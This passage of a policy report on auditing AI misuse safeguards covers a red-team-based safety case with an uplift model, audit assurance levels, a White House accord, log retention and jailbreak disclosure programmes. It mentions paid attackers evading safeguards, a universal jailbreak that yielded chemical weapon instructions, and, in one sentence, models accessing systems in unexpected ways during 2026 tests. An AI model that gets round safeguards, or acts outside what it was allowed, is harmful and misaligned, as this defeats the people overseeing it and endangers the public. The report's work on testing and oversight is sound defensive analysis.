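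Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the method for an imaginary developer. Several of them work at the institute. Their main claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards does not raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one known path to harm. (A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.)
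- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, help along that path won't raise the risk above T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

To support the claim about the known path, experts write a set of harmful requests, and paid attackers try to get them answered. The developer records how much time each attacker spends evading the safeguards. When it would have banned an attacker's account, it tells them so and adds a time penalty instead, because a real ban would interrupt the test. The penalty is based on how long a separate team took to get around the identity checks.

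The developer then turns hours into harm with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. In simplified form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

An attacker's chance of success rises with the time they spend on the harmful task itself. Time spent evading safeguards doesn't increase that chance, so attackers who face good safeguards have made less progress when they give up.

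Suppose ten novices a year each spend six months on an attack that would do $1 billion in damage. Without AI, 0.1% would succeed. With an unguarded model, 1% would succeed within three months and 4% within six. If evading the safeguards takes as long as the work on the attack, six months with the guarded model gets an attacker as far as three months with the unguarded one.

- No AI model: 10 × $1 billion × 0.1% = $10 million
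- Unguarded model: 10 × $1 billion × 4% = $400 million
- Guarded model: 10 × $1 billion × 1% = $100 million

The guarded model therefore adds $90 million a year in expected harm. If T is $100 million, the developer can release it. With 12 attempts a year instead of ten, a difference no expert can reliably detect, the model would add $108 million and the developer would have to hold it back.

### Where the argument is weakest

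Clymer and colleagues list "expert assessment" as the only evidence for many of the links in their example. Experts vouch that the novices' path is the only one that matters, that the test requests resemble real ones and that the estimates in the uplift model are conservative. Hiring more attackers would not strengthen any of these links. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. An examiner could ask the developer to recalculate with each expert estimate doubled and halved, and to show which changes move the result past T.

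One link depends on an assumption about how people use the model. In the test, the developer repairs a jailbreak after three successful requests or 24 hours, but in real use it repairs them only every 24 hours. The paid attackers therefore face a harder task than real ones. Clymer and colleagues consider the test fair because, in their example, experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. That may be right for someone working slowly in a laboratory. But an attacker who has the model carry out a break-in by itself could use hundreds of answers in an hour, and the test would overstate the safeguards' strength against that attacker.

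The case also gives the developer a month to respond when the risk is heading above the threshold T. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to pass T after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow for harm that takes only days, and they leave fast threats to later research. Their argument suits biological weapons better than cyberattacks, since an attacker might use an exploit the day they get it.

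The evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is weak. It consists of the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. Neither rules out a mistake by the developer, such as the one that left Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. An automatic alarm that sounds when a classifier stops producing scores, with a record of every time the alarm sounded, would be much better evidence.

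### What an auditor can see at each level

The developer writes its own safety case, so somebody else has to check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong |
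|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with classifiers on and off, and some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring failure | Staff may not follow the written procedures |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | The provider followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
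| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Everything, including relevant internal messages | The conclusion is very likely true across the company | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tries to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

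A level 1 auditor could send harmful requests to Fable with its classifiers on and then off to see how much difference they make, but would largely have to rely on Anthropic's account of how it runs them day to day. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, reads the records of release decisions and checks that the system under test is the one customers use. Level 2 is probably the lowest level that could show compliance with a programme duty, because such a duty concerns what a company does in practice.

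Even a level 2 audit might have missed that the classifiers were off for contractors, if the auditor had sampled only the public service. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about a company's best-known system but overlooks a riskier one. A level 3 audit covers every system.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and level 3 possibly by early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Level 4 was not yet feasible, but they think governments might eventually need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

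### Who is independent enough to do it?

Illinois will forbid auditors from having financial ties to the developers they audit or charging fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think a ban on such fees is necessary but too weak, because an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the client. They want the industry to move towards paying auditors with money that doesn't come directly from the audited company, and they would require this at level 3.

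Auditors in other fields often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An audit firm whose only clients were six AI companies paying equal fees would get about 17% from each, which is above both limits. The firm would need work from other clients, or AI auditing would need a looser limit.

Finding qualified people is a bigger obstacle to more audits than money. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of six leading developers would cost about $6 million a year, which is trivial for companies of that size. But many qualified people own shares in AI companies or recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor's supervision. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided the audit report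 names those people and their interests.

Auditors also need oversight. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

### Retesting and secret tests

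An audit of a classifier can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose tying each audit certificate to specific conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and suspending or downgrading it when one of them changes materially. They would review governance and other slow-changing matters once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor the fastest-changing settings automatically.

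Nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change. An auditor could keep 10,000 secret test requests and run them through the classifier after every update. The auditor should compare the results request by request, because the overall detection rate can hide new failures. If a new version caught 40 harmful requests that the old one missed but let through 40 that the old one caught, the rate would stay the same. The auditor should order a fuller review if the new version misses anything critical that the old one caught.

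This works only if the tests stay secret. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission. They also suggest planting distinctive data among the tests, so that an auditor can later detect whether a model has trained on them. Biology tests also need to be kept from everyone else, because the questions and model answers may be dangerous.

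Misuse classifiers make it harder to keep an auditor's tests secret from the provider. Providers monitor their services for harmful requests and save them for study, so an auditor's best attacks on the live service would end up in the provider's logs. The auditor could use a separate, sealed copy of the system, but would then have to prove that it matched the live one. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that protects both the tests and the model, though only on small systems that were not in public use.

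### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess them. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

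The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force that oversees it agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
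| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance |

The companies have to hire an auditor by December 31, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired in December will also have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January, and each company sets its own standards.

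It isn't clear whether the auditors will examine misuse classifiers. The September text covers biological and chemical risks, which suggests they should. But The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls due in January should ensure models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes a model misbehaving on its own, as several did during tests in 2026. A company could hire an auditor to study only that problem and not misuse by users who ask for exploits.

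Public accounts of the accord also do not specify how much access the auditors will get, who counts as independent, or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings. A company could keep its promise with a level 1 audit on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, or with something weaker. In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. An auditor could compare those reports with a company's own records.

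### Thirty days of logs

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them, according to *Covered Models*. An examiner who asks in March about a request from October will probably find that the text has been deleted. With 30 days of records, an auditor who comes once a year could read about 8% of the year's traffic. By contrast, Part 504 requires banks to keep the records behind each annual certification for five years.

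Many customers think 30 days is already too long. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle confidential material, and some had contracts under which AI providers stored nothing. Anthropic says it needs the stored traffic to detect attacks spread across many requests and the theft of customers' login details.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise Anthropic offered in September 2026. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. While Anthropic phases in this system, eligible customers can use Fable for internal work without any data retention, though the real-time classifiers still check every request.

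OpenAI is testing a similar system. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal about suspicious patterns without seeing the prompts or answers behind it.

These designs protect confidential work, but they leave the evidence spread across customers. An auditor would need each customer's permission to check how often the flags were right. Anthropic's announcement includes no requirement that customers report what their reviews found, so Anthropic may not know either. Its contracts could require each customer to report every month how many flags its staff confirmed, dismissed and never opened. These counts would reveal nothing confidential, and they would show which customers never opened their flags.

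Providers could also store the record of what the classifier did separately from the conversation text. A log that holds only the time, the classifier version, the score and the action is much less sensitive than a conversation, and a provider could keep it for five years. An auditor could use it to find outages, or to confirm that a threshold changed on the day the provider claimed. The auditor could not tell from the log whether a score of 0.45 was a mistake. Reviewers could preserve some evidence of mistakes by labeling a random sample of conversations before the provider deletes them, and keeping the labels.

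### Jailbreak reports as audit evidence

Much of the best evidence about a classifier's failures comes from people outside the provider. A jailbreak disclosure programme lets them report what they find. An auditor can use dated reports to measure how long each repair took, and can retest old jailbreaks to see whether the repairs lasted.

Few developers collect such reports properly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the SpaceX business, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

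Anthropic has separate reporting programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks and for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The cyber programme produces better audit evidence because outsiders can confirm what they reported and when. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing anything, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The weapons-risk programme requires researchers to apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and keep their findings secret even after Anthropic has fixed the problem, unless it consents to disclosure. However, the cyber programme pays nothing, which may put off some skilled researchers.

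A short list of reports of weaknesses may mean that the classifier is strong, that nobody knows where to send a report, or that staff ignored what arrived, so an auditor should not treat it as a good sign. Companies have a reason to ignore reports, because a plaintiff could use a documented weakness to prove negligence. To check whether the list is complete, the auditor can ask known researchers for copies of what they sent and look for each one in the provider's records. The auditor could also send a genuine jailbreak through the public channel under another name and time the response.

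Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse eventually receive the reports. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and let the researcher publish after a limited period for repairs. It would also publish repair times for each model, so an auditor could compare a provider's figures with a record the provider did not write. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process, although it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.
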